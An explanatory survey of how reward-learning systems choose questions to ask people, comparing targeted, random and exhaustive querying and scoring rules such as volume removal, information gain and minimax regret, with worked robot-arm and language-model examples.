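# Asking People to Clarify Their Preferences: Targeted, Random and Exhaustive Questions in Reward Learning

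## What the learner asks, and the three ways of choosing a question

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what a person wants from that person's behaviour and answers. Engineers use it when they cannot write down the goal themselves, for example when a robot has to move around people in a kitchen, or when a language model has to give the better of two possible replies. Because people have limited time and patience, much of the research concerns which questions the system should ask them. It can choose questions based on what it is uncertain about, pick them at random, or ask about everything that might matter.

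### The coffee cup and the laptop

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person teaching a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions. They also want the arm to keep clear of a nearby laptop, but controlling everything at once is hard, so the demonstrated paths pass the laptop at varying distances. Later the arm keeps the cup upright but passes uncomfortably close to the laptop, because the demonstrations alone did not show whether that distance mattered.

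In the simulated version of this task a bystander is also near the table, and the researchers measure four features of each path: horizontal distance from the laptop, horizontal distance from the bystander, height above the table, and how upright the cup stays. A feature is any measurable aspect of behaviour that may matter to the person. A reward function is a rule that scores behaviour by how well it matches what the person wants, and it is what the learner tries to recover. Most of the robotics work assumes a linear one:

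R(ξ) = w·φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + wₖφₖ(ξ)

Here ξ is a whole path, φᵢ(ξ) is feature i added up along that path, and the weight wᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature. A positive weight on laptop distance means the person likes paths far from the laptop, and a weight of zero means indifference. The learner knows the features and has to find the weights. The linear form cannot express "distance matters, but only within half a metre" unless someone builds that limit into the feature.

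A query is any question the learner asks the person. Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, sorted robots' questions into three types. In a label query, the robot performs a motion and asks whether it was right. In a demonstration query, it sets up a situation and asks the person to show what to do. A feature query asks about an aspect of the task directly, as in "does the distance from the laptop matter?" In their study, 12 people learned tabletop tasks from videos and could ask whatever they liked, and 82% of their questions were feature queries.

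Robots in the later literature mostly ask for comparisons instead, showing a person two options and asking which one they prefer. The usual reasons, given by Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, are that people cannot reliably put a number on a robot's motion and that even experts find it difficult to steer an arm with many joints through a good demonstration.

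### From an answer to a probability

People make mistakes when they compare things, so the learner needs a model of how answers depend on reward. The standard one goes back to a 1952 paper by R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry. For two paths A and B,

P(person picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[R(A) − R(B)]))

The rationality coefficient β expresses how reliably the person's answers follow their true reward function. Suppose the true weights are 0.6 on distance from the laptop and 0.8 on distance from the bystander. Paths A and B differ only in laptop distance, where A scores 3 and B scores 1, so their rewards differ by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. With β = 1, the person picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^−1.2), or about 0.77. With β = 3 the probability is about 0.97, and with β = 0 it is 0.5. Doubling every weight and halving β would leave these probabilities unchanged, which is one reason researchers cap the length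 of the weight vector, usually at 1.

The model implies that people answer less reliably when two options have similar rewards. A labelling experiment in *CLARIFY* (2025) supports this. People compared pairs of short behaviour segments from simulated control tasks. As the difference in reward between the segments grew, they found more of the pairs clear and judged them more accurately.

The learner uses the model to revise its posterior, meaning its probabilities over possible reward functions after the answers so far. Suppose a learner considers only two laptop weights, 0.6 and zero, and holds them equally likely. It shows the person paths A and B, and they pick A. The probability of that answer was 0.77 if the laptop matters and 0.5 if it doesn't, since the paths are then equally good. The learner multiplies each starting probability by the corresponding answer probability, then rescales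 the results to add up to one. Its probability that the laptop matters rises from 50% to 61%. A second such answer would raise it to 70%, while a first answer of B would have lowered it to 32%.

If the learner had instead shown two paths equally far from the laptop, one with the cup level and one with it tilted, both hypotheses would have predicted the same answer, and the posterior on the laptop would not have changed. Some questions are more informative than others, and the learner can often work out which before it asks.

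Real weights vary continuously, so a learner cannot list every possibility. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh approximate the posterior with 1,000 sampled weight vectors and apply the same update to those.

### Why the demonstrations leave the matter open

Demonstrations get a similar treatment. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, make the probability of a demonstrated path proportional to exp(βR(ξ)), so that better paths are likelier but poor ones still occur. This single β assumes that the demonstrator attends to every feature equally well. Merker and colleagues drop the assumption and give each feature its own coefficient:

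P(ξ) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁(ξ) + β₂w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + βₖwₖφₖ(ξ))

Attention βᵢ and importance wᵢ enter the formula only as a product, so the laptop term vanishes if the person does not care about the laptop (w is zero) and nearly vanishes if the person cares but was watching the cup (β is close to zero). In both cases the distance varies widely from one demonstration to the next, and more demonstrations given with the same divided attention would not separate the two explanations. A feature is underspecified if it matters to the person but the data so far reveal little about it. Merker and colleagues treat wide variation as a warning sign and then ask the person about the feature.

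The laptop is one case of a general problem. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves results about which reward functions a given kind of data cannot distinguish, even in unlimited quantity. Demonstrations cannot separate two reward functions that lead an expert to behave identically, and comparisons cannot separate two that rank all paths identically. Often this is harmless, as when doubling every weight leaves the ranking of paths, and so the arm's behaviour, unchanged. The ambiguity matters only when the remaining candidates lead to different behaviour, for example when one of them would send the cup past the edge of the laptop. A different kind of evidence may then distinguish them.

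### Whether to ask, and what to ask

Studies of querying often conflate whether the learner should ask a question with what it should ask if it does.

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues separate the choice of what to ask from the choice of whether to ask. Their robot scores a query by its information gain (the expected reduction in the robot's uncertainty, measured in bits) minus a penalty for the person's effort. It asks the query with the highest score, and stops asking if even that score is negative.

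*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) deals almost entirely with whether to ask. It covers training language models on human preferences. In each round, the algorithm receives a prompt, proposes a pair of responses, and measures its uncertainty about which one the person prefers. It asks the person only if this uncertainty exceeds a threshold, so with a threshold of zero it asks every time.

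Uncertainty alone is a poor guide to whether to ask. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) point out that systems built on information gain typically keep asking until they reach a fixed budget or a confidence threshold, even if the answers would not improve the task. If every path open to the arm stays a metre from the laptop, the learner may have no reason to ask about laptops, even if it has no information about the person's view of them. Their assistant estimates how much an answer would improve its action, subtracts a penalty for the exchange, and asks only if there is still a gain over acting at once.

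When to ask also depends on the person's other commitments. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several software agents that share one human supervisor. An agent that has other work to do can do better by asking early, because the supervisor can answer while the agent works. The model has separate penalties for interrupting the supervisor and for the time the answer takes, so an agent that finds the information itself and withdraws its question incurs only the penalty for interrupting. *Ask Before You Optimize* (2026) notes that recent research on clarifying questions covers when to ask and when to stop, as well as what to ask.

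The distinction affects how to read a result. Suppose an assistant asks half as many questions as one that always asks, and performs equally well. That is evidence about whether to ask, but it does not show that uncertainty was a good way to choose which questions to ask. Testing that requires a comparison with an assistant that skips half the questions at random, which might have done equally well.

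### Targeted, random and exhaustive querying

A query is targeted when the learner uses its uncertainty to decide what or when to ask. For example, the arm that is unsure about the laptop shows two otherwise similar paths that differ in their distance from it. An assistant that asks only when its uncertainty crosses a threshold is also making targeted queries.

Exhaustive querying asks about every candidate feature, whether or not it is unclear. In one version of the coffee task, Merker and colleagues add four irrelevant objects (an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker), bringing the list to eight features. If only the laptop is unclear, seven of the eight questions are unnecessary. The advantage is that the learner does not have to identify correctly which features are unclear. A targeted learner may never ask about a feature if it is confident and wrong about it. Neither method can ask about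 a feature that is missing from the list. Exhaustive querying also differs from the "always ask" baseline in some tests of assistants, including the one by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, because an assistant that asks at every opportunity can still ask five questions about one matter and none about another.

A random query is one drawn by chance, and here the word needs care, because studies draw different things.

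A random question is often a comparison between two paths, with the pair drawn at random. Biyik and colleagues draw from a fixed pool of 500,000 pairs, built from paths that a simulated robot produced by acting at random. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, a follow-up to the coffee-cup work, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) draw random pairs from the same bank of paths as the targeted ones.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* has two baselines in which the robot names a random feature when it requests another demonstration. The first draws a new feature for each request. With four features, one of them neglected, it has a one in four chance of naming the neglected feature each time and a 76% chance of naming it at least once in five requests. With eight features, the chance over five requests falls to 49%. The second baseline draws one feature at the start and keeps it, so with four features it spends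 every request on the wrong one in three runs out of four.

With language models, the learner can draw a random prompt, a random pair of responses to a prompt, or both. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw random pairs from responses that the model has just written during training. They argue that this pool already contains many useful pairs, so even a random one teaches the model something.

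These baselines differ greatly in strength. A learner that does better than asking about a randomly named feature has shown that it can find the neglected one. It is much harder to beat randomly chosen pairs when nearly every pair in the pool is informative, and a learner may fail to do so more because of the quality of the pool than because of any weakness in the method.

### What a fair test holds fixed

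A fair test gives each strategy the same number of questions, the same pool of options, and questions that take similar effort to answer. Oh and colleagues come close to this. They fix the prompt pool, the starting model, the way it generates responses, and the budgets for labelling and training, and within each setting they change only how the pairs are selected.

In the experiments by Biyik and colleagues, the method that picks questions one at a time composes its own paths, while their batch method and the random baseline both draw on the pool of 500,000. The one-at-a-time method did poorly in two of the simulated tasks. The researchers attribute this to the procedure that composed the paths, so the result is weak evidence about targeting itself. The same method took 36 to 146 seconds to produce each question, while the batch methods took under four, so it compares worse when methods are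 judged by time than by number of questions.

Some types of query take more effort to answer than others. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues used the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on perceived workload, to survey 12 people who answered comparisons and 12 others who gave demonstrations by physically guiding a robot arm. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload was 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for demonstrations, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with groups of this size. One demonstration is therefore not equivalent to one comparison when counting questions. A demonstration also usually carries more information, since the answer to a two-way comparison supplies at most one bit.

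Most of the evidence comes from simulated people, programs that answer queries according to a known reward function, usually with some noise. Researchers use them mainly because real people cannot report their reward weights, so nobody can check directly how close the learner came. With a simulated person, researchers can compute the normalized reward, which is the true reward of the behaviour the learner picks, divided by the range of rewards available. They can also test every strategy on the same simulated person. Biyik and colleagues did this with 100 randomly generated reward functions and simulated people who answered without error.

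Simulated people are convenient, but they typically answer by the same kind of formula that the learner assumes, never tire, and attend to whatever the experimenter specifies. Merker and colleagues simulate a person neglecting a feature by setting its β to exactly zero, and they acknowledge that real demonstrators may give a feature less attention without ignoring it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a language model play the user, and they deliberately give the assistant a different model of the user from the one that produces the answers. This removes one unrealistic advantage, but the answers still do not come from a person.

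## How a question is scored before it is asked

A learner that chooses its own questions must rank them before anyone answers. Researchers have built several scores for this from the posterior and the model of how people answer, and these scores can produce quite different rankings of the same questions.

Suppose a person wants the robot arm either near the laptop or far from it, and the learner considers the two equally likely. When two paths differ clearly in their distance from the laptop, the person has a 90% chance of picking the one they prefer.

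### Volume removal

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, proposed asking whichever question removes the most volume from the space of possible reward functions. Each time the learner updates its posterior, multiplying by the answer probabilities brings the total below one until the learner rescales. The volume removed is the size of that drop. The learner cannot know which answer it will get, so it judges a question by the answer that would remove less. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, give the score as

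V(Q) = min{ E[1 − P(A | Q, w)], E[1 − P(B | Q, w)] }

where A and B are the two possible answers and E is an average over the posterior for the weights w.

As in the game of twenty questions, a good question splits the remaining possibilities in half. If the learner is 90% sure that the person will choose a level cup over a tilted one, the expected answer would remove only 0.1, so the question scores 0.1. The highest possible score is 0.5, for a question whose two answers are equally likely.

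The laptop comparison reaches that maximum. The learner starts with a weight of 0.5 on each of "near" and "far". If the person picks the far path, the learner multiplies these weights by 0.1 and 0.9, which leaves 0.05 and 0.45. The total falls from 1 to 0.5, and it would fall by the same amount if the person picked the near path.

If the learner instead shows the same path twice, the person can only guess, so the learner multiplies both probabilities by 0.5, leaving 0.25 and 0.25. This again removes half the total, so the score is again 0.5. But rescaling returns the probabilities to 0.5 and 0.5, where they started, whereas the real comparison moved them to 0.1 and 0.9.

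Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that this flaw is general. For a question with K options, volume removal cannot exceed 1 − 1/K, and K identical options always reach this limit, so a useless question is always among the highest-scoring ones. They argue that the method had worked in earlier experiments only because the highest-scoring questions are hard to find, so optimizers tended to settle on a question that scored well only compared with similar ones.

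Volume removal can also favour questions that are almost useless. In one example, a household robot is learning how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely. Volume removal favours a question that cuts the range in half, such as whether the person would prefer 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. A perfect answer would eliminate half the possibilities, but a real person can't tell the two speeds apart.

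### Information gain

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues proposed scoring questions by information gain instead. The score uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a set of probabilities p, entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit and a certain outcome has none. The information gain of a question is

IG(Q) = H(w) − E[H(w | answer)]

where H is entropy. In the laptop example the learner begins with one bit of uncertainty. Either answer would leave it 90% sure, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.47 bits. The comparison is therefore worth about 0.53 bits.

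The same quantity can take another form, which explains why the score avoids the flaw:

IG(Q) = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

The first term is how uncertain the learner is about what the person will say. The second is how uncertain the answer would still be if the learner knew the person's weights exactly, which reflects how hard the question is for the person. A good question is easy for the person to answer, but its answer is hard for the learner to predict. Volume removal accounts only for how hard the answer is to predict.

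| Comparison shown | Learner's uncertainty about the answer (bits) | Person's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Volume removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly different laptop distances, 90% correct | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Barely different laptop distances, 55% correct | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Identical paths | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Level cup against tilted cup, 90% choose level whatever they want near the laptop | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

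Volume removal correctly gives the cup question a low score, but it does not distinguish between the other three. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues tested volume removal and information gain on simulated people in four tasks. The simulated people gave an average of 5.1 to 6.0 wrong answers per run with volume removal and 2.8 to 3.5 with information gain. Real participants also found the information-gain questions easier. When "about equal" is added as an answer, a question comparing identical paths no longer scores highest under volume removal, but learning was still faster with information gain in all four simulated tasks.

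Information gain is no more expensive to compute: with more sampled weight vectors, the work grows at the same rate as for volume removal.

The score's accuracy depends on the model of the person, a limitation Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge. If people in the laptop example answered correctly only 70% of the time, the comparison would be worth 0.12 bits, less than a quarter of the calculated score. The learner would also be overconfident, raising its confidence to 90% after one answer when the correct figure would be 70%.

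Information gain is still widely used. Merker and colleagues, in their October 2026 work on aiming comparisons at unclear features, use it to select questions after adjusting the model of which features the person attends to. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) extends it to reward functions represented by neural networks. The hard part there is drawing samples from a posterior over so many parameters. Once the learner has them, it applies the same score.

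### Planning one question at a time

The best first question depends on what the learner can ask next, so ideally the learner would plan a whole sequence, with each question depending on the earlier answers. This is impractical because there are too many possibilities. With a pool of 500,000 comparisons, a search for the best three-question plan would have to consider every choice of three questions and both answers to each of the first two, or about 5 × 10¹⁷ combinations. The general problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

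Learners therefore choose greedily. They ask the question with the highest score, update the posterior, and score the pool again. This takes 500,000 evaluations per question, and the score does not account for questions the learner might ask later.

Bıyık and Sadigh state that greedy selection for volume removal is guaranteed to remove at least a fraction 1 − ε of the volume that the best adaptive strategy would remove, provided it can ask ln(1/ε) times as many questions. Reaching 95% would take about three times as many. But in their 2020 journal article, Bıyık and colleagues point out that the guarantee concerns volume before rescaling, so it guarantees little about learning. If every question showed the person identical paths, each answer would halve the volume, but the learner would learn nothing about the person.

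Their 2019 paper claimed a similar guarantee for information gain, and the 2020 article withdraws it. The guarantee requires that no earlier answers can make a question more valuable. Information gain satisfies this on average but not in every case. Suppose the learner assigns a 90% probability to the person wanting the arm far from the laptop. Another laptop comparison is worth 0.21 bits. If the person unexpectedly picks the near path, that probability drops to 50%, and the next laptop comparison is worth 0.53 bits. A greedy learner will update on the answer and can ask again, but it had no way to account for this possibility when it chose the first question.

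### Choosing several questions at once

Even greedy selection can be slow, because the learner must update its posterior and search again after every answer while the person waits. In batch selection, the learner picks several questions together, typically ten in the work of Biyik and colleagues, and updates only after the person has answered them all. Several people with similar preferences can also answer at the same time.

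In a batch, the learner chooses the tenth question without using the first nine answers. It can also waste questions on near-duplicates, since questions similar to the highest-scoring one usually score high too. Two copies of the laptop comparison score 0.53 bits each but yield only 0.74 bits together, because the second answer mostly confirms the first. If the learner is equally unsure about the bystander, and the two preferences are unrelated, one question about the laptop and one about the bystander would yield 1.06 bits.

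Scoring whole batches would account for the overlap, but there are far too many. Biyik and colleagues calculate that choosing the best ten questions from a shortlist of 200 would mean evaluating about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ batches. They use approximations that trade some information for variety. In one, the learner repeatedly finds the two most similar questions on the shortlist and discards the less informative of them, until ten remain. Their preferred method uses a determinantal point process, a probability model that favours varied sets. With its simplest settings, the weight it gives to a pair of questions is

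g₁² g₂² (1 − s²)

where g₁ and g₂ are the information gains and s is the similarity between the questions, from 0 to 1. Two identical questions get a weight of zero however informative each one is. The learner builds its batch by adding one question at a time, each time taking the one that most increases the corresponding quantity for the whole set.

In theory, asking questions in batches could be much less efficient than asking them one at a time. Bıyık and Sadigh extend the volume guarantee to batches by assuming that only one question in each batch removes any volume, so batches of ten may need ten times as many questions. This bound is deliberately pessimistic, and it has the same weakness as the original volume guarantee.

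### Information that makes no difference to behaviour

A more basic objection to information gain, however the learner plans its questions, is that it can favor questions whose answers don't affect what the arm does. If weights of 0.6 and 0.8 on laptop distance lead to the same path around the table, finding out which is right gives the learner information but doesn't change the path.

In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) drew 3,000 random weight vectors for a simulated car and found the best path for each. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the paths clustered around a few values, because many different weights produced nearly the same driving. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a learner seeking information about rewards may request demonstrations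 to measure exactly how bad a situation is, even though it already knows to avoid it. The paper adds that this may be worthwhile when the reward function is itself the object of study, as in research on animal behaviour.

### Minimax regret

An older approach starts from the decision that the learner has to make. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, measure how much the learner could lose by acting on what it knows now. Regret is the difference in reward between the best available behaviour and the behaviour the learner chooses. For a path ξ, reward weights w, and a set W of weights that fit the answers so far, the calculation has three steps:

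Regret(ξ, w) = max over ξ′ of [R_w(ξ′) − R_w(ξ)]

MaxRegret(ξ) = max over w in W of Regret(ξ, w)

MinimaxRegret(W) = min over ξ of MaxRegret(ξ)

The first line gives the loss if w is the truth, the second gives the worst loss consistent with the answers so far, and the third picks the path whose worst loss is smallest. Regan and Boutilier define these for policies (rules for acting in every situation) rather than paths, but the logic is the same.

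Suppose the arm can take a near, a middle or a far path. Someone who wants the arm near assigns these paths rewards of 10, 7 and 0, and someone who wants it far assigns them 0, 7 and 10. The near and far paths each risk a loss of 10, while the middle path always loses 3. The middle path is therefore the safest choice, with a minimax regret of 3. If the learner knew which person it had, regret would fall to zero. If a shelf blocked every path except the far one, regret would already be zero, but showing the person recordings of near and far paths would still have an information gain of 0.53 bits.

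The minimax regret approach needs no probabilities for the reward functions, only a list or range of those still possible. It guarantees that the learner can lose no more than the minimax regret if the true reward function is among them. Its weakness is that an unlikely but disastrous possibility counts as much as a likely one. The basic version also assumes every answer is correct, so one wrong answer could rule out the true reward function. Regan and Boutilier list noisy answers as a problem for later work.

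### How few questions regret needs

Regan and Boutilier asked a simulated person about individual rewards instead of asking for comparisons of paths. Each question had the form "is the reward for taking this action in this situation at least b?", where b is the midpoint of the range still possible, so each answer halves the range. The learner has to decide which of the many combinations of situation and action to ask about.

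They tested two rules for scoring questions. The first asks about the reward with the widest remaining range, so it depends only on uncertainty. The second, the "current solution" rule, multiplies the width of each reward's range by how often the reward would matter, measured as how often a policy reaches the situation and takes the action. It uses either the learner's current policy or the policy that could outperform it by the most, whichever gives the higher frequency. If neither policy reaches the situation, the learner does not ask about it.

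In 20 randomly generated problems with 50 unknown rewards each, the current-solution rule found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. It found a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50 and needed the rest to prove that the policy was good. Most of the rewards received no questions, while a few important ones received up to eight.

By the end, the total width of the ranges was still 67.8% of its starting value. The widest-range rule had reduced it to 15.6%, yet regret fell more slowly per question under that rule. This is strong evidence that uncertainty about the reward function is, by itself, a poor guide to what to ask.

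A larger test, with 900 combinations of situation and action, involved dividing computing resources between two servers as demand changed. Regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which covered only 106.5 combinations on average, or 12% of the total. When the learner used maximin, a more cautious criterion that plans for the lowest reward it might receive, the same kind of selection rule led to questions covering 68% of the combinations.

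Part of the saving came from the structure of the server problem. For instance, the researchers gave the learner the constraint that more resources never make a server worse off, so one answer could rule out values elsewhere. They did not test random querying, and the simulated person made no mistakes. The results show how much a learner can safely leave unknown, but they don't estimate how many questions a real person would have to answer.

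Calculating regret also takes a lot of computation. The exact calculation was practical only for small problems, so in the server task Regan and Boutilier used an approximation that took under three seconds each time.

### Regret with uncertain answers

Wilde and colleagues brought regret to comparisons and allowed for mistakes. Their learner looks for two weight vectors that are both likely but would lead to very different results if it confused them. It then shows the person the best path for each. The score is

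P(w₁) P(w₂) [r(w₁, w₂) + r(w₂, w₁)]

where P is the posterior probability and r(w₁, w₂) is the regret from following the best path for w₁ when w₂ is true. Identical paths score zero because confusing them costs nothing. The questions also tend to be easy, since a large regret means that the person should have a clear preference.

Experiments with simulated people compared the regret score with information gain over ten questions, and each experiment ran 200 times. In a driving task with four features, choosing questions by information gain recovered the weights more accurately, but the resulting driving was about equally good. The simulated people answered correctly with an average probability of 0.94 for questions chosen by regret and 0.84 for those chosen by information gain.

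Regret and information gain led to different behaviour when there were more features. In an extended driving task, regret brought the path error close to zero in most runs by the eighth question, while information gain made little progress after the sixth. In a navigation task with 19 weights, the two methods recovered the weights equally badly, but regret found the best path in nearly all runs after five questions, while information gain still had an average path error of about 0.15 after eight.

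The regret and information gain methods used different pools of questions in the driving tasks, which could have made the comparison unfair. Wilde and colleagues report that the driving results did not change when information gain was given the same kind of paths as regret. In the navigation task, both methods used the same pool. The study did not include random querying.

Learning the weights may still be useful, since the person may later want the robot to do something else. Wilde and colleagues tested this by measuring how well errors in one driving situation predicted errors in others. The correlation was 0.92 for errors in the path and only 0.28 for errors in the weights, which supports judging a learner by its behaviour. But in the navigation task, neither error predicted performance on a new route. Each weight in that task applied to a particular area of the map, so a learner that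 asked only about areas relevant to one route would learn little that applied to the next.

### Scoring the differences that matter

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, responded to the objection by letting the designer decide which differences between reward functions matter. The designer supplies a measure f(w, w′) of how well two reward functions agree. The learner then asks the question after which two reward functions drawn from its posterior should agree most:

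Score(Q) = E over answers [ E over w, w′ from the updated posterior of f(w, w′) ]

In the laptop example, let f be 0 if two reward functions lead to the same path and −1 if they do not. Before any question, two randomly drawn reward functions lead to different paths half the time, so the average is −0.5. After an informative comparison, the posterior is 0.9 and 0.1, so two draws lead to different paths with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, and the score is −0.18. A comparison of two identical paths would leave the score at −0.5. If the learner is only deciding between weights of 0.6 and 0.8 that produce the same path, every question scores 0, so none is worth asking.

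Updating the posterior separately for every possible question and answer would be slow. Ellis and colleagues rearrange the formula so that the learner can score every question with one set of samples from its current posterior. The learner still chooses questions greedily. They also show that information gain is a special case, in which f is the logarithm of the posterior probability of w after the answer.

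Regret fits the same idea, since f could be the loss from acting on one reward function when the other is true. The regret score of Wilde and colleagues is based on the single worst confusion, weighted by its probability, whereas Ellis and colleagues average over all possible confusions. To calculate regret, the learner must also find the best behaviour for each candidate reward function, which can be impractical for a complicated robot. Ellis and colleagues avoid this by using measures that compare reward functions directly. One depends on whether two reward functions predict the same answers to a set of comparisons, and another on whether they assign similar probabilities to a set of paths. A third, EPIC distance, ignores differences that would not change the best policy.

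They tested the method against information gain in three settings, each time learning a reward function in one domain and evaluating it in another:

- **Artificial data.** Paths had 15 features, and ten of these had a different distribution in the second domain.
- **Feeding a patient.** The learner asked about the movements of one model of robot arm in order to learn where a different model should hold a spoon.
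- **Writing quality.** The learner asked about comments from a Reddit forum on veterinary advice, then had to judge comments from a philosophy forum. Simulated people scored the comments by features such as reading difficulty and relevance.

The new scores did better than information gain in all three, by up to 85%. This is good evidence for choosing questions with the intended use in mind, but the tests suited the method, whose measures of agreement can include examples from the second domain, while information gain does not account for where the reward function will be used. Ellis and colleagues did not compare their scores with regret or random querying. The answers again came from simulated people, who chose the better option about 95% of the time.

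In the writing task, the score based on predicted answers eventually beat the one based on path probabilities, even when success was measured by path probabilities. It was not yet ahead on that measure after the first few questions. Ellis and colleagues suspect this is because questions were selected greedily, and the question that most improves a measure now may not be the one that improves it most in the long run.

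## What has been proved about targeted and random questions

A high score is a reason to ask a question first, but it does not show how many questions the learner will need in total. Researchers have proved upper limits on that total for several targeted learners. Proofs that random querying does worse are much rarer, and the main one uses a problem designed for the proof.

### The easiest case for choosing questions

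Suppose a person accepts any distance from the laptop above some limit between 0 and 100 centimetres, and always answers correctly when the arm asks whether a given distance is acceptable. An arm that keeps asking about the midpoint of the remaining range finds the limit to within a centimetre in seven questions. An arm that asks about randomly drawn distances needs about 200, because it could work out the answers to most of its questions from earlier ones. To find the limit to within a tenth of a centimetre, the first arm needs 10 questions and the second about 2,000. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives this kind of threshold problem as the standard example of what a learner can gain by choosing its questions.

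Ranking items also takes fewer comparisons when the pairs are targeted. According to *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the number of comparisons needed to rank K items grows like K² log K when pairs are chosen at random, and like K log K when they are chosen as a sorting program would choose them. Ten items form 45 pairs, and seeing them all by drawing at random takes about 200 draws. Merge sort, a common sorting method, needs at most 25 comparisons to rank the same items.

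Savings this large depend on error-free answers, and repeated halving sends most of its questions to close calls, where people are least reliable.

### A rare prompt that random sampling misses

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, study a language model that must pick the best reply to each of many prompts. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training such models on people's preferences.) They assume that the reward is linear in known features and that answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. They judge the learner by its worst prompt:

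Gap = max over prompts of [reward of the best reply − reward of the reply the learner picks]

Das and colleagues consider a learner that draws prompts uniformly at random and asks about a pair of replies to each. It then fits the weights that make the answers most probable and uses them to pick replies. Their first theorem proves that, for at least one problem, this learner almost always keeps a constant gap if it asks far fewer questions than there are prompts, so a larger budget within that limit need not help.

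The construction has two groups of prompts. The two replies always differ in the same way in the larger group but in a conflicting way in the smaller one, so learning from the larger group misleads the learner about the smaller.

For example, suppose a person gives brevity a weight of 0.4 and safety warnings a weight of 0.8. On 9,999 ordinary prompts, reply A scores one point higher than reply B on brevity and the same on warnings, so A is better by 1 × 0.4 = 0.4. On a single prompt about medication, A scores 0.6 lower on brevity and 0.8 higher on warnings, so A is again better by −0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.4. A learner that asks about 100 random prompts has a 99% chance of missing the medication prompt. If it does, it learns from the person's answers that brevity is good but learns nothing about warnings, and its weight on warnings stays at the starting value of zero. On the medication prompt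 it then picks B, the shorter reply with fewer warnings, and gets 0.4 less reward than it would have with A. Warnings are an underspecified feature here, like the laptop in the coffee task.

The targeted algorithm that Das and colleagues propose measures its uncertainty about a pair of replies as

U(z) = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

where z is the difference between the replies' features. The matrix H adds up the differences the learner has already asked about, giving more weight to those with less predictable answers. U is large when z points in a direction that earlier questions have barely covered. For each prompt the algorithm finds the pair of replies with the largest U, and it asks about the prompt whose pair has the largest U of all.

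In the example, if H starts as the identity matrix, U is 1 for both kinds of prompt. One question about an ordinary prompt lowers U to about 0.89 for ordinary prompts but only to 0.96 for the medication prompt. The algorithm therefore selects the medication prompt for the second question, before there is any evidence that warnings matter.

Das and colleagues prove that, with d features and T questions, the gap is with high probability at most of order d√(κ/T), ignoring logarithmic factors. The loss on any prompt is at most the error in the estimated weights multiplied by U for that prompt. The algorithm always asks about the prompt with the largest U. Each question shrinks U in its own direction, and there are only d independent directions, so the largest U falls on average like √(d/T). The error in the weights contributes another factor of about √d.

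The constant κ grows with the largest possible difference in reward between two replies. When one reply is far better, nearly everyone gives the same answer, so an answer reveals little about the exact difference. κ is about 10 if rewards can differ by at most 2, and about 3,000 if they can differ by as much as 8.

Das and colleagues also prove that no strategy can guarantee a gap smaller than order d/√T. They set every weight to either +1/√T or −1/√T, which is too small for its sign to be determined reliably from T noisy answers. Any learner will therefore get a fixed fraction of the signs wrong on average, and each wrong sign adds an amount proportional to 1/√T to the gap. Even a targeted learner needs about four times as many questions to halve the guaranteed gap, whereas one more question was enough in the error-free threshold problem.

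### Why ordinary data may be easier for random querying

The constant gap depends partly on judging the learner by its worst prompt. In the medication example, the average loss over all 10,000 prompts is only 0.00004, so an evaluation on typical prompts would find almost nothing wrong. The worst-prompt measure makes sense if a mistake about medication could be disastrous, but it is a poor guide to average quality.

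Rarity matters too. If one prompt in ten were about medication, 100 random draws would miss them all only about 0.003% of the time.

Random querying can match the targeted rate when the differences between replies are spread evenly across all d features. Random questions then cover every direction, so U falls like √(d/T) for every prompt. The argument that Das and colleagues use for their own algorithm then shows that the random learner's gap also shrinks like d/√T, apart from the effect of κ. Targeting may still reduce the number of questions by a constant factor, but it cannot improve on that rate in general.

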